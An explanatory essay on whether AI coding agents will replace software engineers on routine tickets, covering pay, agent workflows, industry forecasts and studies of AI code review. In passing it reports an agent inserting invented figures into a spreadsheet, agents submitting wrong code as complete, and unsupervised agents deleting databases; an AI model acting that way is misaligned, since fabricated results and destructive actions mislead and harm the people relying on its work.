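# AI agents and salaried software engineers: substitution on routine ticket work and the demand for labour in software

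## Tickets, engineers and coding agents

Managers and lead engineers at software companies assign much of the programming as tickets, which are written requests for one bounded change to a program, such as a bug fix or a small feature. Until about 2025, nearly all tickets went to software engineers, well-paid employees with degrees and several years of practice. Coding agents, which are AI systems that read, write, run and correct code by themselves until they submit a result, can now complete many of the same tickets. Economists and engineers disagree about whether firms will therefore want fewer engineers or a different kind of engineer.

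### From request to release

A firm in New York that uses a company's billing software might complain that an invoice produced at 8:30 p.m. on 31 March is dated 1 April, which puts the expense in the wrong quarter. A support worker at the software company then opens an entry in its bug tracker, a shared database of requests for changes, with a title, a copy of the invoice and the steps that reproduce the fault. At other companies, a tester might have caught the fault first. *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' guide to these occupations, lists documenting and reporting defects among testers' duties.

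Somebody then has to specify what the program should do instead. The server that produces the invoices keeps universal time, four hours ahead of New York in spring, and the program prints the server's date. It could print the date at the seller's head office or at the customer's billing address, and the two can differ. A product manager, the employee who decides what the software should do, asks the finance team, chooses the billing address and adds an example to the ticket: an invoice produced in New York at 8:30 p.m. on 31 March must carry the date 31 March. The lead engineer gives the ticket a priority and assigns it.

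Demirer, Musolff and Yang's *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) describes the steps that follow on GitHub, a platform where teams store and discuss shared code. The engineer creates a branch, a separate version of the program that she can change without disturbing her colleagues. She finds the lines that print the date, changes them, and records the edit as a commit, a reversible set of changes with a short description. She also writes an automated test, a few lines of code that create the invoice from the example and check its date. The test fails on the old code and passes on the new code.

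Next she submits a pull request, a proposal to add her change to the shared program. A colleague reads it and can ask for revisions. On this ticket, a careful reviewer would ask whether credit notes take their date from the same lines. Once the reviewer approves, one of them merges the change into the main version. A release engineer, or an automatic process set up by an engineer, then packages that version for customers with a version number and a list of changes. A ticket counts as accepted once people have reviewed and merged its change, whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

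The tracker records most of a ticket's history: who reported the fault and when, who took it on, the discussion, each change of status, and a link to the pull request. It rarely records the hours spent. A ticket that stayed open for nine days may have needed forty minutes of work, so researchers with tracker data can count finished tickets and measure delays, but they usually have to find labour time elsewhere. A closed ticket is also weak evidence that the fix worked. If the new code prints the wrong date for a customer in Sydney a month later, the complaint arrives as a new ticket, and unless somebody links the two, the firm's records will show two finished tickets without showing that the first fix was faulty.

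### Which tickets are routine

A ticket is routine when its goal is clear and someone can check the result, so that little judgement about what to build remains. The invoice ticket became routine when the product manager added her example. A day earlier it contained only a complaint, and nobody had settled which city's date was right. Settling such questions can be much of the skilled work on a ticket.

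Replacing an outdated library (a ready-made component from another supplier) is usually routine, as is adding a column to a report. Investigating a ticket that reads "checkout feels slow" is not routine, nor is fixing a crash that happens once a fortnight and that nobody can reproduce. Adding subscriptions to a system built for single sales is even less routine, because choices made in the first week constrain all the work that follows.

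A routine ticket can still be hard, since a plain, checkable fault may sit deep in a twenty-year-old program and take a good engineer three days to fix. The same request can also be routine at one firm and not at another, because a reviewer can check a change in minutes if the program has thorough automated tests but must reason through the consequences by hand if it has none. Official statistics do not count routine tickets and trackers have no standard field for them, so any estimate of their share of engineers' work depends on who classified the tickets.

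### What an engineer costs

The median US software developer earned $135,980 a year in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, compared with $50,980 for workers in all occupations. The lowest-paid tenth of developers earned less than $82,460 and the highest-paid tenth more than $214,670. The median was $164,550 at software publishers, which employ a tenth of developers, and $132,050 in computer systems design, the largely contract-based industry that employs 29 percent of them.

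Large technology firms pay far more, much of it in shares, which the official wage figures leave out. Meta (2026) describes its pay as base salary, cash bonus or other variable pay, and equity. In Meta's work-visa filings for 2025, base salaries mostly ran from $150,000 to $250,000, and up to $450,000 for software engineers, according to Entrepreneur's *Here’s How Much Meta Pays Employees*, which draws on a Business Insider review of more than 5,000 records. The Miami Herald, crediting Wired, reported that median total compensation across all Meta staff, not just engineers, fell from $417,400 in 2024 to $388,200 in 2025.

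*Google Salary Levels in 2026*, from the careers site The Interview Guys, lists median total pay at Google as about $189,000 for a newly graduated engineer, $272,000 one level up, $380,000 for a senior engineer and over $500,000 for a staff engineer, the rank above senior. These figures are approximate because they come from pay packages that employees chose to report to the website Levels.fyi.

Employers pay more than salary for each hour of work. For professional workers in private industry, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) gives average wages of $50.53 per hour worked in March 2026, plus $22.46 in benefits, which include paid leave, bonuses, insurance, retirement contributions and payroll taxes. Benefits are 30.8 percent of total compensation, or 44 percent of wages. The median developer's salary is $65.38 an hour over a standard year of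 2,080 paid hours, and adding 44 percent for benefits brings it to about $94.

That estimate is rough. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation Summary* (2026) implies nearly the same mark-up in June, 46 percent, for all full-time private-sector workers. Developers' own mark-up may be a little lower, since health insurance costs an employer much the same for someone on $136,000 as for the average professional on about $105,000. But the $94 excludes shares, recruitment and office space, and shares make the most difference. A senior Google engineer's $380,000, spread over the roughly 1,830 hours worked a year after paid leave, comes to more than $200 an hour before insurance, retirement contributions and payroll taxes.

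If the invoice ticket takes an engineer three hours and a reviewer half an hour, the labour costs about $330 at the median developer's rate and over $700 at the senior Google engineer's. An agent saves money only if its tokens (the units of text by which firms pay for AI models) and the remaining human time cost less than that.

### Three generations of tools

Demirer and colleagues divide AI coding tools into three generations. The first is autocomplete, which became widely available with GitHub Copilot in June 2022. It suggests the next few lines as the engineer types, and she accepts or ignores them. These tools and the chatbots that engineers ask about code are coding assistants, meaning that a person still writes the program.

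Agents that work beside the engineer followed in early 2025. The engineer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent searches the program, edits several files, runs the code and corrects its mistakes while she watches, interrupts and approves. Agents that can work unattended came next. On 19 May 2025 GitHub introduced one that an engineer can assign to a ticket in the issue tracker, as she would a human colleague. It starts a virtual machine in the cloud, works there and notifies her when a draft pull request is ready.

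The table follows one ticket through each generation. It draws on Demirer and colleagues and, for the specification, on Bhati's (2026) survey of these systems, *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle*.

| Step | Autocomplete | Agent beside the engineer | Agent left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specify the change | People | People | People, sometimes from an agent's draft |
| Find the relevant code | Engineer | Agent, engineer watching | Agent |
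| Write the change | Engineer, with suggestions | Agent, engineer approving | Agent |
| Run tests and correct | Engineer | Agent, engineer steering | Agent |
| Open the pull request | Engineer | Engineer, with the agent's summary | Agent, as a draft |
| Review, merge, release | People | People | People |

The last two columns overlap in practice. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can be used either way, and an engineer may steer one closely in the morning and leave it a large task over lunch. Some firms also let agents do part of the reviewing, so the bottom row describes the usual arrangement, not a technical limit.

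Inside an agent, the language model produces only text. A surrounding program turns some of that text into actions on a computer, such as opening a file or running a command, and passes the output back to the model, which produces the next step. On the invoice ticket the loop might run like this:

1. The agent searches the code for the place where invoices get their date, and opens the file.
2. It writes a test from the example in the ticket and runs it. The test fails, which confirms the fault.
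3. It edits the lines that print the date and runs all the program's tests. The new one passes, but an older test for credit notes now fails.
4. The error message goes back to the model. The agent opens the credit-note code, corrects it and runs the tests again.
5. Everything passes. The agent commits the change and opens a draft pull request with a description.

Both halves of this arrangement matter. Bhati describes how Princeton researchers multiplied the share of real bug reports a model could resolve by giving it better commands for navigating, editing and testing code, without changing the model. The loop also depends on a check that returns a usable result. If the ticket had contained no example and the program had no test for dates, the agent could have finished at step three with a tidy change that printed the date at the wrong address.

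In December 2026 the best agents, which run on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled engineer a day or more. A ticket like the invoice date is well within their range. In April, Bhati wrote that the leading systems could resolve roughly four in five of the GitHub bug reports in a standard benchmark, and cited Anthropic's report that its own agent wrote most of the company's code. Engineers have also changed how they work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran an experiment on how much AI speeds developers up. In February it reported that a growing number of developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Some participants ran several agents at once, so METR could no longer reliably measure how long each of their tasks took.

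### Programmers, developers and what the statistics count

US statistics split the people who write software into two main occupations. Computer programmers (code 15-1251) mostly write code. *Computer Programmers*, an entry in the Labor Department-sponsored database O*NET OnLine, defines them as working "from specifications drawn up by software and web developers or other individuals". Software developers (code 15-1252) also analyse what users need and design the program. Developers held about 1.7 million jobs in 2025, compared with 121,200 for programmers in 2024. Developers are also better paid than programmers, whose median pay was $100,390 in May 2025.

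On paper, then, routine tickets are programmers' work, but in practice programmers and developers are hard to tell apart. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers* acknowledges that their duties overlap in some businesses, and O*NET's sample of programmers' job titles includes "Java Developer". Crane and Soto (2026), two economists at the Federal Reserve, had a similar problem in *AI and Coder Employment*. O*NET's list of developers' tasks is mostly about designing software and meeting clients, so developers scored low on coding in a measure based on it. Crane and Soto compared this with what developers report doing at work, concluded that they are hands-on coders, and overrode the score.

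The engineer who fixed the invoice date would almost certainly appear in the figures as a software developer. Developers do most ticket work, so a fall in the number of programmers is weak evidence about ticket work as a whole. Part of such a fall can also be a change of job title, since the Bureau expects some of the more skilled programming tasks to move from programmers to developers.

The distinction between tasks, jobs and occupations affects how to read every employment figure. Fixing the date is a task. The engineer's job is all the tasks one employer pays her to do, including reviewing colleagues' changes, answering the support desk and arguing about next quarter's plans. Her occupation is the category in which statisticians group her job with similar ones. AI exposure scores, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do or already does, generally start from tasks,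 whereas firms hire and dismiss people by the job. If agents take over a fifth of ten engineers' tasks, they free two engineers' worth of time. The firm can then employ eight engineers, or keep all ten and work through the tickets that nobody had got round to.

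## The view that agents will replace engineers on ticket work

Several heads of AI and software companies expect firms to use agents to employ fewer engineers rather than to clear more tickets. The most prominent is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude Code. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, he forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months and might write essentially all of it within twelve. He said programmers would still decide what a program should do and whether its design was secure, and AI would make them more productive in the meantime. But he expected AI to take over these remaining tasks eventually, saying that "all those little islands will get picked off by AI systems".

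Amodei went further in Davos on 20 January 2026, saying that models might be six to twelve months from doing "most, maybe all of what SWEs [software engineers] do end to end" (transcript in Digital Watch, *The Day After AGI*, 2026). On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February, he described a scale that starts with AI writing 90 percent of the lines of code. Further along, AI does all of engineers' present tasks, but they could still manage and take on higher-level work. The scale ends with "90% less demand for SWEs, which I think will happen".

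Christian Klein, who runs the business-software company SAP, told the Australian Financial Review in June 2026 that in three or four years SAP might reach a point where "no one [will be] developing software inside SAP any more" (ERP Today, *SAP Says AI Could Replace Its Coders*). Thorsten Ball, co-founder of the coding-agent company Amp Code, wrote in September 2026 that engineers who "shove tickets into agents and report back to humans" will no longer be valuable (*What I believe about the future of software development*). He also thinks that knowing how to solve business problems with software will matter more than ever.

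Mechanize, a start-up that set out to automate software work, was recruiting engineers when its founders published *How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025). They also distinguish between writing code and the whole job. They expect AI to write the vast majority of code soon, but think software engineering as a whole may be among the last white-collar jobs to be automated, because it includes planning, coordination and management.

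Ball and the Mechanize founders expect agents to take over tickets while people with engineering knowledge decide what to build, whereas Klein and Amodei can foresee firms with few engineers or none. Amodei, Ball and Mechanize all sell coding agents or the means of training them, so they have a reason to encourage belief in replacement. They also see new systems early, so their forecasts are worth checking against the record.

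### How the dated forecasts have fared

Amodei forecast that AI would be writing 90 percent of code by some point between June and September 2025. The forecast was wrong for the industry as a whole, as ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* reported six months after he made it. Amodei maintained that it had come true within Anthropic, then narrowed the claim to many of the company's teams. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published a little over seven months after the forecast, estimated that AI wrote about 50 percent of the company's merged lines on average, and 90 percent on a minority of teams. The estimate is based partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees.

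Amodei's second forecast, that AI might be writing essentially all code by March 2026, was right about the direction but too early. A month after that date, Bhati cited Anthropic's report that its agent wrote most of its code, which is still less than essentially all. The report also comes from the company that builds the tool.

The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how many engineers it replaces. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90 percent of code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes low-value code so easy to write that people produce a lot of it. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei himself called the 90 percent mark "a very weak criterion" and complained that people had taken him to mean that firms would need 90 percent fewer engineers.

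His forecasts about the job itself are still unresolved. The period covered by the Davos forecast ends on 20 January 2027. Agents arguably do most well-specified coding tasks already, but "all" would include the environments, feature tests and memos that Amodei lists as part of the work. Klein's forecast can be checked between mid-2029 and mid-2030. Amodei gave no date for the 90 percent fall in demand, so nobody can check that forecast yet.

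### The argument step by step

The case for replacement begins with the fact that a routine ticket is bounded and has a result that someone can check. Checks help an agent while it works, because it can try again when a test fails, and they help AI developers train it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. Erdil and colleagues point out that scoring is easy when a pull request must pass a thorough set of existing tests, but much harder when a customer gives open-ended instructions or when code must be judged on how easy it will be to maintain. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is more cautious than Amodei about AI in general, but he told the same Davos audience that coding is easier to automate partly because its output is verifiable.

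The next step in the argument is that agents cost less than people. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) gave the same 16 tasks to people and to agents. They hired 48 qualified freelancers through Upwork, three for each task, and ran four agent set-ups. The tasks covered data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, so only some involved software. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 a task. OpenHands, an open-source agent, cost $0.94 a task when it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and $2.39 on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. On tasks that both people and agents completed, the agents took 88 percent less time.

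Both models are now old, and the agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 percent lower than the freelancers'. One agent could not read a set of scanned bills, so it put invented but plausible figures in the spreadsheet. The costs also leave out the time people spend overseeing the agent, which can be large. Freelancers who handed whole tasks to AI tools worked 17.7 percent slower than those who used none, partly because they had to check and debug the results.

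Before counting the cost of checking, an agent would be cheaper than a freelancer even if many of its attempts failed. If only one attempt in three succeeded, at $2.39 an attempt, each success would cost about $7, which is $18 less than the freelancer's price. But somebody has to pick out the successful attempt, and eleven minutes of a median developer's time, at roughly $94 an hour, would use up that $18. Salaried engineers cost much more than these freelancers, so a firm that employs them could save more, but the saving still depends on the cost of checking.

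Agents also work at any hour, and a firm can run many at once, so a team with 300 routine tickets waiting would not have to queue them behind ten engineers. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, told Amodei that an employer takes a risk on each new hire but can run more copies of a model it has already vetted, and that each copy can read the company's files and messages in minutes.

The view also rests on how fast agents have improved. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, reports scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real GitHub bug reports. Early systems resolved about 1.7 percent of the tasks, the best resolved over 50 percent of a vetted subset by late 2024, and top agents passed 70 percent by late 2025. The benchmark's tests are lenient, however. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, calculated that stronger tests reject 18.6 percent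 of the submissions that had passed the vetted subset.

A harder test shows the same trend over a shorter time. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, by the Amazon researchers Cuadron and Gupta (2026), tests agents on 280 chains of 20 successive requests, built from the histories of open-source Python projects. An agent completes a chain if the final program passes every hidden test. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, completed 39 percent of the chains. Opus 5, released in July, completed 62 percent, and Opus 5.5, released in September, completed 67 percent.

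The last step in the argument is competition. If one company pays $330 in labour for a ticket and its rival pays a few dollars plus the labour for a short review, the first company must charge more, accept a lower profit or adopt agents. Amodei expects adoption to take time at large companies, where legal, security and compliance staff have to approve a new tool, but to be faster than for any earlier technology.

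This step has the least evidence behind it. Vredenburgh and Wong (2026), in *Will AI replace coders*, object to inferring what will happen to jobs from what a model can do. They give the example of virtual reality headsets, which worked but never spread through workplaces as their makers had predicted. The Mechanize founders give another counterexample, from software itself. In 2000 a web developer had to write a large amount of code for an endlessly scrolling page, and a few lines now do the same, yet the number of software engineers grew over those 25 years. Competition forces a firm to use the cheaper method, but the firm can use the gain to build more software instead of cutting engineers. Some companies already attribute layoffs to AI, although their announcements are weak evidence of the cause.

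### Whether agents can also do the checking

An agent that writes the invoice fix saves an engineer three hours, but the engineer still has to spend half an hour reviewing it. To remove engineers from routine tickets altogether, firms would have to let agents review the work too. Monperrus, a software engineering researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, argues that firms should do this.

Monperrus makes two arguments against the usual arrangement, in which agents write code and people review it. First, people cannot properly check hundreds of lines of plausible code by reading them, so they approve whatever looks right and passes the tests. Second, agents multiply the number of pull requests while reviewers' hours stay fixed, so the queue grows and each review gets more hurried. Developers at large organisations already spend 10 to 15 percent of their working time on review. Monperrus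 would have an independent agent review every change and call in a person when the agent is unsure or the change is risky. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code where a named person must answer for the result.

Monperrus draws on earlier work, with no new experiment, to claim that agents can meet every goal of code review: finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes. Evidence from actual projects is less favourable. According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), over 95 percent of agents' review comments concerned defects or code improvements, while human reviewers also dealt with testing, understanding and the transfer of knowledge. Projects adopted only 16.6 percent of the agents' suggestions, a significantly lower share than for human suggestions. In the 3,109 pull requests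 studied in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), teams merged 45 percent of those that only agents had reviewed and 68 percent of those that only people had reviewed. Part of that gap may arise because teams leave the changes they care least about to agents.

A deeper problem is that the code's author and its checker may miss the same faults. Suppose the invoice ticket had not specified a city. An agent that assumed the seller's head office would write both the code and the test on that assumption, and a second copy of the same model might well accept it. If two checkers each miss a fifth of faults, one fault in 25 gets past both when their misses are unrelated, but one in five does when they miss the same faults, so the second check adds nothing.

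Agents have done poorly as code reviewers in recent tests. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models judge finished code. Half of the code was correct, and the other half was wrong code that an agent had submitted as complete. The models were right 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Seven of them, including all four Claude models, accepted 77 to 95 percent of the wrong code. The other three, all OpenAI models, rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct code. Shared blind spots cannot be the whole explanation, because the models did badly on each other's work as well as their own.

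Shen and colleagues gave the reviewers better conditions by letting three Claude 5.5 models run the program and write their own tests while examining 90 changes to Django, a widely used web framework. All 90 had passed the benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong according to a stricter test. Counting repeat reviews across all settings, the models rejected only 27 of 315 correct changes but accepted 290 of 495 wrong ones. Opus 5.5 accepted 67 percent of the wrong changes at low effort and 45 percent at high effort. These figures may understate the models' accuracy, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes the bug report may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. Each Opus 5.5 review cost about nine cents, compared with $47 for half an hour of a median developer's time.

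Neither experiment tested human reviewers on the same code, and Monperrus doubts they would do well. He cites a 2015 paper on Microsoft, which concluded that code reviews there do not find deep, logical bugs.

To cover the blind spots, he would use several independent reviewers built on different models and require them to agree. Specialised models would handle security. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) offers some support for mixing models. One review by the author's own model and one by a different model together found 56.7 percent of planted errors, compared with 42.7 percent for two reviews by the author's own model. A lightweight second model gave no advantage.

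The quality of the reviewer seems to matter more than its independence. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming-contest problems, then review and rewrite the solutions without running them. Claude's review raised GPT-5.5's pass rate from 71.6 to 89.7 percent. GPT-5.5's review lowered Claude's from 91.4 to 82.8 percent, and Claude's review of its own work did not change its pass rate. No pairing beat Claude alone, and a firm that already writes its code with the strongest model has no stronger one to check it.

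A better reply may be that the check doesn't have to come from an expert reader. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that verification had failed, and let them try one repair after each failed request, the average share of completed chains rose from 51 to 59 percent. After an agent had repaired a mistake, later requests failed no more often than on code that had been right all along. Anyone who uses a program can report that it is wrong, including the product manager who asked for the change. Such a check would catch a wrong date on an invoice but would be much less likely to catch a security hole.

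### What must be true for the view to hold

Agents will replace engineers on routine tickets only if the following claims are true. Each can be tested.

1. On firms' own private code, teams accept unattended agents' changes about as often as engineers' changes, and the agents' changes need no more repair in the following months.
2. An accepted ticket costs less from an agent than from an engineer once the firm adds overhead, meaning the cost of specifying, reviewing, redoing and repairing the work and running the tools.
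3. Agent reviewers let through no more escaped bugs (faults that reach users) than human reviewers do. A firm could assign comparable low-risk changes at random to one or the other and count the bugs.
4. Product managers and support staff can write tickets that agents carry out correctly, without an engineer to work out what the request means.
5. Firms that hand the most tickets to agents go on to employ fewer engineers than similar firms that hand over few, instead of keeping their engineers and shipping more software.

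## The view that engineers will stay to specify, check and answer for the work

In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), like Amodei, expect agents to write most of the code and think the share of AI-written code is a poor guide to how many engineers firms need. But they reach the opposite conclusion about jobs. Amodei expects AI to take over the remaining tasks one after another, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep some of them however capable the models become.

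### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor compare software development to a sandwich with three layers. Deciding means framing the problem, specifying what the software should do and planning the work. Executing means designing and writing the code. Delivering means testing, checking, integrating and maintaining it. An engineer may move among all three in an afternoon. On the invoice ticket, the product manager was deciding when she chose the billing address, the engineer was executing when she changed the lines that print the date, and the colleague who reviewed the change was delivering.

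Agents have reduced the work of writing code. Narayanan and Kapoor cite GitHub data from Demirer and colleagues, in which agents increased the amount of code far more than the number of releases. Narayanan and Kapoor think that specifying the work, checking it and answering for it resist automation for reasons that better models will not remove.

What to build depends on users' needs, market trends, the organisation's priorities and sometimes regulation. AI will take over some of these decisions. But once every firm can hand a decision to AI, making that decision well no longer gives a firm an advantage, so human judgement becomes valuable in higher-level decisions. Because software keeps getting more complex, Narayanan and Kapoor see no limit to this process.

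Narayanan and Kapoor argue that delivery stays with people because a team has to answer for what it ships. They say today's AI is so unreliable that a team would risk its own survival if it shipped critical code without fully testing and understanding it. *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet and argues that societies can still use norms, liability law and regulation to keep people responsible even if reliability stops being a problem.

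Both outer layers require understanding the code, the business and the environment in which the software runs. A reviewer who does not know that credit notes share code with invoices cannot tell whether the date fix is safe. In *Coding is NOT solved*, Ewerlöf (2026) argues from experience of building software with AI that people cannot hand their understanding over to AI and need it to own the result. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the engineer to become something like a crane operator, who controls the machine while it does the heavy lifting.

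### Brooks and the limit on savings

The argument dates from *No Silver Bullet* (1986), in which Frederick Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, predicted that no single development would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. He divided the difficulties of software into essential and accidental ones. The essential difficulties lie in working out the concepts that make up a program: its data, how they relate, and what should happen to them. The accidental ones come from the tools of the day, such as a clumsy programming language or a slow computer. For an invoice, deciding which city's date to use is an essential difficulty, while converting the time zone in a particular language is an accidental one.

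Brooks thought past advances had removed mainly accidental difficulties. Most observers credited high-level languages, which spare programmers from writing instructions for the machine's own circuits, with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. He expected less from later tools because fewer accidental difficulties remained. He did not expect the AI of the 1980s to help much, since the hard part was "deciding what to say, not saying it". He thought clients cannot know exactly what they want until they have tried some versions of the program.

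His limit on savings follows from arithmetic. If coding takes a share *s* of the time on a project and a tool makes coding *k* times faster, total time falls from 1 to 1 − *s* + *s*/*k*, which cannot fall below 1 − *s* however large *k* becomes. If coding is a third of the work, the tool saves at most a third of the time, and output per hour rises to at most 1.5 times its previous level. A tenfold gain would require coding to be at least nine-tenths of the work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research from 2019 that put coding at 9 to 61 percent of developers' time, depending on the study. At those shares, cutting coding time to zero would raise output per hour by a factor of between 1.1 and 2.6.

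The limit protects fewer jobs than it might seem to. If a team of nine saves a third of its time and has no extra work to do, six people can do the job. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid that conclusion only because they expect cheaper software to raise demand for it.

The shares are also very different on a routine ticket. Suppose the product manager spent an hour settling the invoice date, the engineer three hours on the fix and the reviewer half an hour. If an agent took over all of the engineer's part, the human work would fall from four and a half hours to one and a half, and the firm could finish three such tickets with the human hours that one takes now. An average over the whole job includes meetings and long-range planning, whereas somebody has already made most of the decisions on a routine ticket by the time an engineer picks it up.

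The share of the work left to engineers isn't fixed either. Brooks counted design among the essential difficulties, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor put it in the layer of work that agents are compressing. An agent that works out how to restructure three files does some of the work that Brooks thought tools would barely speed up. Brooks also recommended quick prototypes to find out what clients want, and agents have made prototypes easy to build. However, the engineers' share grows if agents produce more code than people can check.

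### Which decisions in a ticket need a person

Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-RPG*, compared 163 bug reports and feature requests from 31 open-source projects with the changes that developers eventually merged. On average, each change had to meet 4.53 requirements that the request did not state. In one case, a user of the data-cleaning program OpenRefine complained that it stripped spaces from tab-separated files even when the trimming option was off. The user did not say that the handling of comma-separated files had to stay the same.

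Of those 4.53 requirements, 1.81 were about what the software was meant to do or what its terms meant in the business. The other 2.72 were about the technical setting, the interfaces, the layout of the code and the structure of the data. An agent can often find these by reading the program.

Agents still missed many of the unstated requirements. Across three agent programs and six models, they resolved 31.5 percent of the tasks, and in most combinations of program and model, missing an unstated requirement was the most common cause of failure. But they were most reliable on intent and scope and weakest in areas such as code conventions and the meaning of data, so better models could reduce much of the shortfall. The experiment was also harsh because agents could not ask questions. The list of requirements came partly from the developers' own solution, so an agent could also fail by making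 a different but sensible choice. The models were not the strongest available in December 2026.

Agents do much better on incomplete bug reports when they can ask questions. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) deleted details from real bug reports, and the success rate of an agent running on an open-weight model fell from 43.8 to 23.7 percent. They then trained a small model to ask questions before the agent started. With about three questions per report, the success rate rose to 36.8 percent. Another AI model with access to the full report answered the questions, whereas real users would know less and reply more slowly. Still, the questions it could answer tended to be about behaviour that a user can observe rather than the program's internal state, so the person who reported the fault could often answer them without being an engineer.

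A routine ticket, then, needs a person mainly to choose between two defensible behaviours when nothing in the code or the firm's records settles which one the firm wants. On the invoice ticket, the product manager made that choice with the finance team before an engineer was involved. The engineer's harder contribution may be noticing that there is a choice to make, since a customer who complains about an invoice date would not think to mention credit notes. This is a reason to keep someone who knows the system, but agents can also search the code for whatever else a change affects, and they may get better at it.

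### Whether accountability is a fact or a rule

Narayanan and Kapoor's first reason for accountability is that today's agents are unreliable. Better models would weaken this reason, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the outer layers' resistance does not come from limits on capability. Their second reason is a choice about rules, which people can change.

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, require whoever submits a patch to review all the AI-generated code in it and take responsibility for it. Under the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, an agent may not add the "Signed-off-by" line with which contributors certify their patches. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the policy grew out of a maintainers' meeting in 2025, and the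 developer who promised to write it down did not commit to enforcing it.

Courts may be slower than software projects to accept code that nobody has read. Seemann (2026), in *Releasing AI-generated software*, sees no inherent barrier to releasing such code, because human review has always missed faults and an AI process only has to miss fewer. But he expects judges to look for the person who approved the release, since they cannot send a model to prison. He compares this with Denmark, which approved Tesla's self-driving system in June 2026 but left the driver responsible for the car.

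A rule of this kind guarantees that somebody signs for the work, but it does not determine how many hours that takes. An engineer who now answers for ten changes a week could answer for a hundred if her employer, its customers and the courts accepted thorough testing in place of reading the code. To conclude that such a rule protects jobs, Narayanan and Kapoor must also claim that an engineer cannot answer for code she does not understand.

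Practice is already moving away from that standard. The programmer Simon Willison, whom Narayanan and Kapoor cite on how tiring it is to supervise agents, admits in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* (2026) that he no longer reviews every line agents write, even for software that other people rely on. He compares this to using another team's image-resizing service in a large company, where he would read the instructions, try it out, and look at the code only if something went wrong. The comparison makes him uneasy because an agent, unlike a team, has no reputation to lose. He also worries that each success makes him more likely to trust an agent at the wrong moment.

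Accountability matters more when a fault can do more harm. A company can correct a wrong date on an invoice by issuing a new one, but a fault in software that controls a car's brakes or a radiotherapy machine can kill people. Accountability therefore protects engineers' hours best in dangerous or regulated software, where Monperrus would also keep human approval, and least on routine tickets in ordinary business software.

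### Vibe coding and supervised use

Some commentators object that firms will stop paying people to supervise agents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that stories of badly supervised agents deleting databases spread because they are unusual, and are not evidence of a new norm. They concede that nobody has good data on whether such carelessness is becoming more common.

They separate two practices that people often call by the same name. In vibe coding proper, the user tells an agent what to do, does not watch it work or review the code, and notices only obvious faults. In supervised use, which they call agentic engineering, a person stays in control and answers for the result. They accept that many projects fall in between, but conclude that a company cannot ship serious software by replacing engineers with unqualified vibe coders.

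The distinction described professional practice well in 2025, but it fits less well now. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed 99 more, and found that they planned the work and checked what agents produced. In July 2026 Robert C. Martin, author of the programming handbook *Clean Code*, said that he read none of his agents' code and relied on a battery of tests and quality checks instead, although Seemann notes that he has since gone back on some of this. In a comment that Willison (2026) quoted in September, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, listed Anthropic's safeguards for production code, including automated code reviews, security reviews and tests that Claude itself runs. Neither approach is vibe coding, since both involve serious checking, but people do much less of the checking.

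The blogger theahura (2026) raises a more basic objection in *AI is not a normal technology*, having yet to hear why AI could not also manage other AIs. Developers could record people doing any job and train the next model on the recordings. Narayanan and Kapoor can grant much of this, because their case for accountability depends on people continuing to choose to keep control, not on there being a task that AI cannot do. Competition between firms could make that choice expensive.

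Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the forecast that lawyers and accountants will build their own software with agents, leaving less for engineers to do. They say it confuses vibe coding with supervised use. They add that people hoped for the same from FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL, and that it never happened because the obstacle is judgement, not syntax. However, Brooks's essay reports that by 1986 office workers were using spreadsheets and simple databases for many jobs that had once required custom programs. The number of programmers still grew, so the example weakens the claim that only engineers can do such work more than it weakens the prediction that engineers will still be needed.

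### An engineer whose job is mostly tickets

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that human decisions move upward is about the profession as a whole. For an engineer who spends most of her week on tickets, the lead engineer and the product manager already make the decisions one level up. Ten engineers cannot all become lead engineers on the same product. She can move up if the firm starts more projects or she wins one of the existing posts.

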